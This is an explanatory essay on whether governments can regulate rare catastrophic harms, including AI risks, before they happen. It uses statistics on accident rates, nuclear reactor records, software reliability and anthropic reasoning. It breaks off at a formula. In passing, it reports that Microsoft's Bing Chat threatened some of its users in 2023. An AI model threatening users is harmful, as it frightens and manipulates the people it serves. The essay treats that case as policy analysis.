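# Rare catastrophic harms and the limits of learning from incidents

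## The argument and the terms it uses

Governments usually write safety rules after accidents. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators work out why, and the regulator orders airlines to fix the fault. This approach has worked well where accidents are common enough to study and small enough to survive. It works poorly for harms that are very rare, or very large when they first occur, such as a reactor meltdown, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory escape, or perhaps a biological attack planned with an AI model's help. Decades can pass without a case, and then a single case may do more damage than all the lesser accidents combined.

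In this debate, a catastrophe is a harm so large that society cannot accept even one occurrence as a way to learn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about the extreme case, threats to the survival of humanity. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that "there is no opportunity to learn from errors," so somebody has to act on foresight and accept the sacrifices that requires. Critics answer that rules based on foresight also do harm. Others think both sides overlook how much people can learn about large accidents from small ones before any large one happens.

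### The argument in steps

The case against waiting has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Ex post rules rest on observed harms.
2. An estimate of how often a harm happens needs repeated events.
3. Some harms do not repeat, or are intolerable the first time.
4. So for those harms, a government that waits for incidents has no rule in place before the first catastrophe.

Premises 1 and 3 are nearly enough to establish the conclusion, because a rule that waits for a harm cannot come before the first instance of that harm. Premise 2 is needed because a regulator who could calculate the frequency of a catastrophe in advance might act on the calculation without waiting for one to happen.

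The conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes think, because it doesn't identify which unobserved harms deserve a rule, and people can imagine endless first-time disasters. Using step 4 to justify a requirement on a particular technology takes a further premise, that the catastrophe in question is likely enough to justify the burden of preventing it. Support for that premise has to come from something other than a count of past cases. Much of the dispute over AI is about this premise.

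Premise 2 has a statistical version and a practical one. In the statistical version, no useful estimate exists. Nuclear power had this problem in the 1960s, when the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted a probability for a major reactor accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission hired a contractor who had little operating data. The contractor could say only that such an accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second attempt, which combined judgment with failure data and system diagrams, gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The upper limit from the first attempt was thirteen orders of magnitude higher than the lowest probability from the second. The American Nuclear Society reports that the regulatory staff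 concluded the estimates were useless.

In the practical version of the argument, an estimate is possible in principle, but collecting enough data would be impractical or too harmful. The physicist Alvin Weinberg gives an example in *Science and Its Limits*. To show with 95 percent confidence that 100 millirems of radiation causes mutations in mice, a laboratory would have to examine many millions of them, which nobody will do. The problem is worse with catastrophes, because each data point is a catastrophe. Suppose that reactor cores melt once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a regulator wants to measure this rate to within about a third by counting meltdowns. The regulator would need to observe about ten, which would take 100,000 reactor-years, or two centuries in a world with 500 reactors.

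Another way to get a decent estimate would answer the statistical version of the argument, but it would answer the practical version only if it didn't require the catastrophe to happen.

### Which harms the argument covers

Premise 3 lumps together harms with quite different records.

Some catastrophic harms have never happened. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people have to decide using the knowledge they have. The lack of earlier cases was no reason for calm, even though the feared event was impossible. Some of today's unprecedented harms may also turn out to be impossible.

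Other catastrophic harms have happened once. When Weinberg wrote in the mid-1980s, light-water reactors (the most common commercial type) had one core melt on record, at Three Mile Island in 1979. A single event allows only a poor estimate of the rate. If events occur independently at a constant rate and one occurs in a given period, the obvious estimate is one event per period, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of that rate to about five and a half times it.

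Large volcanic eruptions and influenza pandemics are rare, but historians and geologists can list enough of them to estimate a rough frequency, which is valid as long as the conditions behind the past cases still hold. The statistical version of premise 2 is therefore weak for these events, and the argument has to rely on the other half of premise 3, that the next one is intolerable whether or not anyone can estimate its likelihood.

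Last, some harms would leave no one to learn from them, so an ex post rule is impossible. Anyone alive to consult the record will also find no such harm in it, however high the risk was.

AI models raise more than one of these kinds of worry, which is a reason to doubt any single verdict on whether "the evidence" about AI risk is sufficient.

### Incidents, precursors and the burden of proof

An incident is an observed event in which a technology caused harm or could have done so. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, threatened some of its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that nobody was harmed, but the event still fits this definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advisers from more than 30 countries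 and international organisations, describes incident reporting more narrowly, as documenting cases in which AI "has caused direct or indirect harm". Taken literally, that description would exclude the Bing Chat incident.

It would leave out near misses too. A near miss is an incident that caused little or no harm but would have caused much more if circumstances had been slightly different, as when an airliner landing in fog stops a few metres short of another. A precursor is an incident that forms part of an identifiable chain of events leading to a catastrophe. If a reactor loses its normal cooling and a backup pump then fails to start, two steps in a known sequence leading to a core melt have occurred, even if a second pump prevents the melt. US nuclear regulators run a programme that scores such events. An incident is a precursor because of its place in the chain, even if nobody in the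 control room felt it was a close call.

Event counts mean little without exposure, the amount of operation over which the events are counted. Five hundred reactors running for two years make 1,000 reactor-years. Three pump failures over 1,000 reactor-years is an observed rate 100 times lower than three over 10 reactor-years.

Ex post regulation consists of rules or liability that a government imposes after it observes harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers this approach for AI. In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, it asks that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply to people who use AI to break the law. Ex ante regulation consists of requirements that apply before any harm occurs, such as the licence an owner must obtain before switching on a reactor.

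The last two terms, rule-in and rule-out, describe who has to prove what. Under a rule-in standard, a government or company restricts a model only once somebody has shown that it is dangerous. For example, a law might leave a model unrestricted until testers show that it helps novices build a weapon. Under a rule-out standard, a developer releases a model only after showing that the model poses no serious danger. Several developers moved partway towards this standard in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A strict rule-out standard would have blocked the releases, but the companies did add the safeguards because they could not show the models were safe, without requiring proof of danger.

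### The demand for evidence in AI policy

An early official statement of the rule-in position in the United States came in November 2020, before ChatGPT, in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020). Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told federal agencies that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations that address specific and identifiable risks" could help American companies, and that agencies must avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard". People often attribute these words to Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer. Kratsios did not sign the memo, but he endorsed it publicly, and the White House science office helped draft it, according to FedScoop's *'Avoid a precautionary approach' when regulating AI applications, OMB tells agencies* (2020).

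The memo is of limited use in settling the question now, for two reasons. First, it covered only "narrow" AI, built for specialised tasks. Vought's January 2020 draft had expressly excluded "strong" or "general" AI as "more theoretical". Second, it judged a harm unacceptable if expected costs exceeded expected benefits. An expected cost is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so for a harm with no record, the test requires a probability that, according to premise 2, we cannot obtain. Kratsios has not opposed all regulation since then, either. In January 2026, Kratsios told a House subcommittee that regulation of AI in particular sectors might be viable and necessary, IAPP reported.

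Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has made the case more fully. His statement to a US Senate forum, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), complained that people predicting the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data to substantiate their claims". *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argues that governments should leave the existing regulatory regime only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". A marginal risk is a new class of risk, such as internet worms, that a technology introduces and old policy cannot handle. Casado considers discussion of AI's marginal risks "still very much based on research questions and hypotheticals".

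Casado cites two failed alarms. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far stronger models have since been in use for years with minimal effect on the threat landscape. Many also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado knows of no meaningful example. Both are fair points against the people who raised those alarms, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because a harm expected once in many years of use would probably not have appeared by December 2024 even if the worry was sound. Casado has also acknowledged having an interest in the debate, and Fortune (2024) reported that Casado told an audience, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?"

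Bias aside, acting early has drawbacks that a complete case for ex ante rules has to address. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) argues that rules written specifically for a technology while its uses are still uncertain are prone to what economists call targeting errors, meaning that they both forbid beneficial uses and miss the actual harms. Compliance costs also burden small firms the most.

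Some politicians have tried to hold both positions. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from large AI models. In his veto message, quoted in a California Assembly analysis of a later bill, Newsom rejected waiting for a major catastrophe before acting, but also declined to accept any solution not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of academics, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The state then passed SB 53, which requires developers to be transparent about their safety plans and to report incidents.

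*Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024), an article from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, responds directly to the statistical version of the argument. It grants that nobody has statistics on the catastrophes AI researchers predict, but denies that this is a good reason to delay regulation. In 1980, geologists were fairly confident that Mount St. Helens would erupt, even though it had been quiet for more than a hundred years and they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes. Months before September 11, 2001, the FBI had enough intelligence to see that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft, although nobody had ever deliberately flown an airliner into a skyscraper.

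Both examples show that a warning can be sound even when it isn't based on how often the harm has occurred. They are less useful for telling sound warnings from unsound ones, because both were chosen after they came true, and the article doesn't count equally specific warnings that proved wrong. There was also more evidence about the volcano than the article suggests. Geologists had dated the deposits from its earlier eruptions, and weeks of earthquakes and a bulging flank preceded the major eruption. That looks more like a case for reading precursors than for doing without data. The Center for AI Policy calls the danger from very powerful AI as straightforward as any first-time disaster can be, but this assumes that AI researchers understand the mechanism as geologists did, and by the article's own account they mostly don't.

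Casper and colleagues object to the demand for evidence for a different reason. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will systematically miss certain problems. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and the firms that regulation would affect fund much of the research. A prominent 2024 call for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more proof.

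The example given for harms without precedent is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. That record helped make engineers complacent, and they neglected safety warnings. The example is strong, but it shows something slightly different from what premise 2 requires, because there was evidence before the disaster and the people in charge gave it too little weight.

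The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, document security and report incidents. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but not a rule whose purpose is to produce evidence. For Casper and colleagues, the lack of knowledge is the reason to pass such a rule. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

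They call the downside of a registration rule, a bit of unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration but less obviously so for all fifteen measures together, given the point about small firms. A deeper difficulty is that process rules help against a first catastrophe only if the documents and incident reports they generate contain some sign of it early enough for somebody to act. The proposal therefore needs an account of what events short of catastrophe can reveal, as the rule-in side does.

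Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed to those risks. The wait is longer for AI than for most products because developers keep much of what they know private, tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and the best systems improve month by month while major laws take years.

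The dilemma is a milder claim than the four-step argument and applies to more kinds of harm. It includes scams and faulty medical advice, where evidence will arrive late and waiting for it is harmful but not absurd. For a harm that fits premise 3, evidence from observed catastrophes arrives too late by definition. Someone who doubts any given probability of AI catastrophe, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do because past data is lacking, can still fully accept the dilemma.

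### The precursor reply

In step 4, "incidents" covers near misses and precursors as well as catastrophes, so a government can wait for an incident without waiting for a catastrophe. Bostrom conceded a version of this point in a footnote, writing that impacts by smaller meteors help to quantify the probability of one large enough to destroy the human species. But he added that most of the serious threats to human survival have no precedent. The strongest form of the precursor reply is that governments can learn about a threat from its precursors even if the catastrophe itself has no precedent.

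Large accidents in complex systems seldom consist of a single event. Several things have to go wrong together, and each of them goes wrong separately far more often than all of them do at once. An analyst can therefore observe the parts and calculate the whole:

rate of catastrophe = rate of precursors × conditional probability of catastrophe

The conditional probability is the chance that a given precursor would have ended in catastrophe. With several types of precursor, the analyst multiplies the frequency of each type by its conditional probability and adds the results, taking care not to count the same chain twice. Suppose a fleet of plants has ten precursors of one type a year, and that two further barriers stand between such an event and disaster. The first barrier fails once in 50 demands and the second once in 40, independently of each other. The conditional probability is then 1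 in 2,000, and the expected rate is one catastrophe from this cause every 200 years. This estimate can be made before any catastrophe has occurred, because the failure rates come from tests and ordinary operation. *Science and Its Limits* notes that enough reactor valves have run for enough years to make pretty good estimates of their failure rates possible, at least in principle.

If this works, it answers both versions of premise 2, because precursors are repeated events that do little harm. Step 4 then no longer follows, since a rule written in response to a precursor is ex post with respect to the precursor but ex ante with respect to the catastrophe. Such a rule also runs less risk of a targeting error than one drawn from imagination, because it addresses a failure that occurred in a system people use. Anyone who still holds that a particular catastrophe would come without warning has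 to describe a sequence of events in which none ever occurs without the others.

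## What a record with no catastrophe can show

People have used AI models on a large scale for about four years, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, without a catastrophe. A short calculation shows how much reassurance that record offers. The same calculation applies to any reactor, laboratory or other system that has not yet failed disastrously.

### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance that none happens in T years is then

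P(no event) = e^(−rT)

If the rate were one a year, four years would pass quietly about 2 percent of the time. If it were one a century, they would pass quietly 96 percent of the time. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, and therefore

upper bound on r ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, if n years pass without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. After four such years, the bound is 0.75 catastrophes a year, which would mean a slightly better than even chance of at least one in any given year. Lowering the bound to 1 percent a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

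The figure of 0.75 marks the level of risk above which the record counts heavily against a hypothesis, and the record barely counts against hypotheses far below that level. It is not an estimate of the risk, which hardly anyone believes is that high. Suppose one person puts the annual rate of AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 0.01 percent. The first should have expected four years without a catastrophe with a probability of 0.961, and the second with a probability of 0.9996. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.96, so somebody who started out thinking the two views equally plausible should now favour the lower rate by 51 to 49. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour it by 20 to 1.

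Four years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a 2022 prediction that AI would cause about one a year. But they are consistent with a rate of one a century, which would still be alarming.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have traced any catastrophe to its source. A pandemic that began with an untraced laboratory escape would not appear in the laboratories' record. And it assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for AI because models become more capable every year.

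### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software whose failure could kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce this to about 340 years.

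Two papers from 1993 became the classic statements of the difficulty. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for ways around it. One candidate was the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the decline in failures as programmers fix bugs, but they found that these models still require far too much testing.

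The other candidate was fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams write several versions of a program so that the system still works if one fails. Suppose two versions each fail in one hour out of 100,000, a rate that a laboratory could measure. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption, and it is hard to check. Two teams may misread the same ambiguous specification in the same way. Confirming independence by experiment would mean looking for joint failures, which takes as many hours as testing the complete system. The precursor calculation, which multiplies the failure rates of separate barriers, depends on the same assumption.

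Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered whether weak evidence from testing, models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice might add up to strong evidence. Combining these sources raises the level of reliability that an engineer can justify, but not by enough, and they concluded that no solution then existed for systems relying on complex software. A program may well meet the one-in-a-billion target even if nobody can demonstrate it from the program's record.

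### After the first event

One catastrophe improves matters less than people might expect, because the 95 percent interval around a single event is so wide. Its lower end is the rate at which one or more events in T years would have had only a 2.5 percent chance, and its upper end is the rate at which one or fewer would have had that chance:

1 − e^(−rT) = 0.025, so r ≈ 0.025/T

(1 + rT)e^(−rT) = 0.025, so r ≈ 5.57/T

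If one AI catastrophe had happened in the past four years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the yearly rate would run from 0.006 to 1.4 catastrophes. The upper end is 220 times the lower.

A first event raises the upper bound on the rate only from 3/T to 4.7/T, calculated in the same one-sided way as the rule of three. It also rules out a rate of zero, which the earlier record allowed. People tend to do this calculation just after an accident, and ending the observation period then makes the rate look higher than it would have looked on a date chosen in advance.

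### Priors and units

The intervals above describe how surprising a record would be at different rates. To say how probable a rate is, an analyst also needs a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rates before seeing the record. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives the same 95 percent bound of 3/T. It has odd consequences, even though the matching bound may make it seem neutral. After four years without a catastrophe, it gives an average rate of one catastrophe every four years and only an even chance of getting through the next four years without one.

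A more flexible method treats prior knowledge as earlier experience. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, express a prior as *a* accidents in *b* years of operation. They add the observed accidents to *a* and the observed years to *b*, then divide the first total by the second to get the new expected rate. In the case of AI, suppose one person's prior is equivalent to seeing one catastrophe in 100 years and another's to seeing one in 10,000 years. After four years without a catastrophe, their estimates become one in 104 years and one in 10,004 years, so the gap between them shrinks only from a factor of 100 to a factor of about 96.

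More events reduce the influence of the prior. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque took one prior from a 1975 US reactor study, equivalent to observing one accident in 3,500 reactor-years, and another from a 1990 study, equivalent to one in 10,000. They combined each with ten core melts in about 15,000 reactor-years. The resulting estimates, 6.0 and 4.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, differ by about a third, although the rates in the priors differed almost threefold.

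The choice of exposure unit can also mislead. Suppose that in four years, with no catastrophe, developers released 100 major AI models and people held a trillion conversations with them. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.75 catastrophes per year, 0.03 per model, or three per trillion conversations. All three bounds rest on the same evidence, although the last sounds the safest. If people hold another trillion conversations next year, the bound per conversation allows up to three catastrophes in that year, compared with 0.75 under the bound per year.

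The right unit for measuring exposure depends on how the harm would come about. If the danger is that some user somewhere extracts instructions for a weapon, conversations or users may be a sensible measure. If the danger is a flaw that all copies of a model share, the number of different models is closer to the real sample size. Even a trillion conversations with one model would not be independent trials, since all the copies could fail in the same circumstances. A newly released model also starts with no exposure, and how far its predecessors' record applies to it is a matter of judgment.

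### The world's reactors

Commercial nuclear power has a long record and a few accidents, so it shows what the method can achieve under better conditions. Analysts usually count core damage accidents, in which a significant part of the reactor's fuel melts. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is a rate of 3.3 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 to 10.

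Other analysts get different figures from the same history. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, adds two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, but leaves out experimental reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque include some experimental reactors and count Fukushima as one accident.

| Accidents included | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years |
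|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima as three | 5 | 3.3 |
| The same list, Fukushima as one | 3 | 2.0 |
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 5.2 |
| The same list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 3.9 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, Fukushima as one | 10 | 6.7 |

Raju argues that counting Fukushima once is incorrect, because each of the three reactors contributes its own years to the total exposure. That is right for estimating the average number of reactors lost per reactor-year, which a reactor insurer would want to know. But the confidence interval assumes independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. A government that wants to know how often it will have to evacuate a region has good reason to count Fukushima once.

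Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three can determine whether the record refutes a safety claim. Under international guidelines, older plants should have a core-damage rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 1.5 accidents on average. Counting Fukushima as three accidents brings the total to five, and five or more would occur only about 2 percent of the time, which is strong evidence against the claim that plants meet the guideline. Counting it as one brings the total to three, and the evidence is weak because three or more would occur 19 percent of the time. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, make a similar comparison and find the gap worrying, but warn that broad conclusions from such small numbers are unreliable. They turn instead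 to the sizes of lesser accidents.

Another difficulty is that reactors changed between 1969 and 2011. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that, under a constant accident rate, Fukushima raised the estimated risk by only 8 percent, because it added one accident to the previous nine. When they allowed for a steady improvement in safety, Fukushima more than tripled the estimate. In a third model, which gave recent years more weight, the estimate rose by a factor of 44, from 0.4 to 20 per 10,000 reactor-years (although the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten). They prefer this last model because their tests rejected the assumption that the years were independent. But giving old data less weight leaves the model with less data to rely on, so a single accident changes the estimate sharply.

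People can misuse a rate even when they agree on it. After Fukushima, a French newspaper article divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. The result was 1.22, and the writers announced that an accident in Europe was certain. But 1.22 was the expected number of accidents, not a probability. Putting it into the formula for no events gives a 71 percent chance of at least one accident, which is still high.

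### Refuting a low rate and confirming one

Reactor companies claim rates far below any in the table. They calculate these rates by probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by modelling the sequences of failures that could cause it. Westinghouse estimated a core damage rate of about 5 in 10 million reactor-years for its AP1000 reactor. Officials of India's state operator gave a figure of 1 in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam in southern India.

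Raju tested the manufacturers' accident-rate claims against the accident record. At a rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, the industry's 15,247 reactor-years through the end of 2012 should have produced 0.0015 accidents. The chance of even one was about 1 in 650, and Raju's list has at least six. Starting from a flat prior, the probability that the true rate is as low as claimed is about 4 in 10²⁴. Raju cautions against taking that number literally, because it depends on a simplified model, but other assumptions also gave tiny probabilities. When Raju assumed that safety improves exponentially with experience, the highest probability for any of the manufacturers' claims was about 2 in 10 billion.

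This result is solid for the fleet that had the accidents but less so for new designs, because Raju capped the improvement over the industry's history at a factor of 50. The AP1000 figure is about 1,000 times lower than the historical rate, so the cap excludes in advance most of the improvement that Westinghouse claims. A defender of the design could say that old accidents in different reactors don't test it, but then the industry's accident-free years couldn't count as evidence of its safety either.

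Boeing is a cleaner example because the prediction and the failures concerned the same equipment. The company estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju reports that it happened twice in the first 52,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 70,000.

A clean record is weak evidence of a very low accident rate unless the record is very long. In 2011, India's prime minister called the country's nuclear safety record "impeccable" after 335 reactor-years without a major accident. The total later reached 394. Raju calculates that, taken alone and with a flat prior, those 394 years justify only 33 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Even if the rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, a country would have a two in three chance of running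 that long without an accident. The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 1 in 131. Confirming the Kudankulam figure from experience would take 30 million reactor-years without a major accident, or 60,000 years with 500 reactors.

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 mistakenly called it significant that some 200 reactor-years had passed without fuel melting. It estimated the rate of melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but 200 reactor-years without melting rule out only rates above about 1 in 67. That record can't show that the rate is as low as the study estimated.

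If the accident rate is very low, no accident should happen in any practical period, so a single accident is strong evidence against such a rate. But an accident is also unlikely in a short period if the rate is moderate, so a short period without one does little to show which rate is correct. If a developer claims that the annual risk of catastrophe from its AI models is one in a million, one catastrophe could therefore discredit the claim, but even a lifetime without one would not be enough to confirm it.

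India's engineers have evidence besides the clean record. Raju says the proper procedure is to start from accidents in the rest of the world, then adjust for any reason to think Indian reactors are more or less safe, such as the number of minor incidents. The calculation from 394 years alone is a reply only to the narrower claim that the clean record by itself demonstrates safety.

### A record long enough to be useful

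For a few catastrophes, the record with no event is very long. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and in that time no asteroid, volcano or natural disease has killed everyone. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including unidentified ones.

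"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" uses the formula e^(−rT), which gives the chance of surviving T years at a constant annual extinction rate r. If the rate were above 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a 10 percent chance of surviving for 200,000 years. If it were above 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The paper treats 1 in 87,000 as a modestly confident upper bound and 1 in 14,000 as a nearly certain one. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared tightens the first bound to 1 in 870,000. Several human species died out during that period, so this tighter bound applies to the loss of the whole genus.

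Independent evidence agrees with the bounds. Fossil estimates of the extinction rate for mammal species are no more than about two per million species-years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as once in 17,000 years, which would exceed the 1-in-87,000 bound if each one killed everybody. But people survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which took place 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

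The bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over that history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so the rule of three can only show that the annual rate of nuclear war is below about 4 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, his estimate would imply an extinction risk in that year alone of more than four times their most cautious upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes.

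The natural bound can still help us assess claims about modern risks. Suppose somebody says that a naturally occurring disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year. That would require modern conditions such as air travel to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound. The person making the claim would need to explain how they did so. There is no such baseline for AI, because earlier generations did not live with it.

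### The anthropic shadow

One objection applies even to the 200,000-year record. Survivors will find no extinction in their past no matter how great the danger was, so their clean record may seem worthless as evidence.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this worry a mathematical form. Let P be the chance that a certain disaster happens in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it if it does. Among the histories that end with living observers, the disaster occurred in a fraction PQ/(1 − P + PQ). Dividing the true chance by this fraction gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

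η = (1 − P + PQ)/Q

Ćirković and colleagues consider a huge volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in a million years (P = 0.5) and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving (Q = 0.1). Only one in eleven surviving histories would contain the eruption. On this argument, survivors who estimated the frequency from their own past would underestimate the danger by a factor, η, of 5.5. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, so they conclude that historical records can't be trusted at all for events certain to kill everyone. Evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's past, such as astronomers' counts of present-day asteroids, avoids this problem.

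Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against this objection by modelling the time humans needed to become capable of studying their own past. If that time was a matter of chance, the correction to the bound was less than a factor of two, even when the expected wait was billions of years. This is because at a high extinction rate, the few lineages that produced scientists before dying out would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short history. The bound fails only if lineages almost never produce scientists before about 200,000 years have passed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before the same behaviour became widespread in Europe.

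Other critics deny that any correction is needed. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on an online forum, describes a hypothetical planet where disasters kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently green. Inhabitants under a blue sky have probably had fewer disasters than average. But if they know how many disasters have occurred, the colour of the sky should not change their estimate of the rate. The essay also describes a player with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Survival is excellent evidence that the player picked the safer gun, even though a dead player could not have considered the question. A commenter replied that the calculation should take survival as given, but later withdrew the argument.

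Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives the fullest version of this reply. Suppose that in n periods people find k eruptions, all of which humanity survived. The probability of that history is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The last factor accounts for survival and doesn't contain P, so the rate that best fits the history is k/n, the observed frequency, whatever the value of Q.

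This is consistent with the factor of 5.5, because the two results concern different questions. If the true chance is one half, survivors should expect to find eruptions in only one period out of eleven. But people who find eruptions in one period out of eleven should not necessarily conclude that the chance is one half. Suppose they find two eruptions in 22 periods. Given that they survived, a count that low favours a chance of one half over one in eleven by about 15 to 1. But if eruptions that deadly were that common, surviving all 22 periods would be extremely unlikely, so the fact of survival favours the lower chance by about 79,000 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour one in eleven by more than 5,000 to 1. Thomas objects that the earlier authors used the first and neglected the second. By the same reasoning, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct their bound.

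The reply rests on a contested premise. Thomas assumes that if a survivor on Earth and a Martian watching from a safe distance have the same facts about Earth, learning which of them one is makes no difference to the estimated rate. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence reject this, and *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that the original argument can work if there are many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history. Thomas still has the better case, because that comparison is very specific and hard even to define outside a toy model.

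The disagreement matters little for most of the harms it covers. Reactor meltdowns and most imaginable pandemics and attacks leave nearly everyone alive and able to record them. Q is therefore close to 1, as is the overconfidence parameter, and the main limit on what people can learn from a clean record is its length.

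## Estimating large harms from the sizes of smaller ones

A record without a catastrophe may contain hundreds of smaller harms. If small and large harms of one kind occur in regular proportions, an analyst can measure those proportions among the smaller harms, where data are plentiful, and use them to estimate how often harms larger than any yet seen will occur. Dutch engineers use this approach for sea dikes. *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* (Thomas, Lemaitre and colleagues, 2016) reports that about 100 years of storm data are enough to calculate how high a dike must be to keep the risk of flooding below one in 10,000 years.

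A government can trust the same approach for reactor accidents, pandemics and harms from AI models only to the extent that the proportions still hold for events larger than any on record.

### The Pareto distribution and peaks over threshold

The sizes of many harms follow a Pareto distribution, at least roughly. It takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth and income. For events larger than some minimum size u, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

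P(X > x) = (u/x)^α

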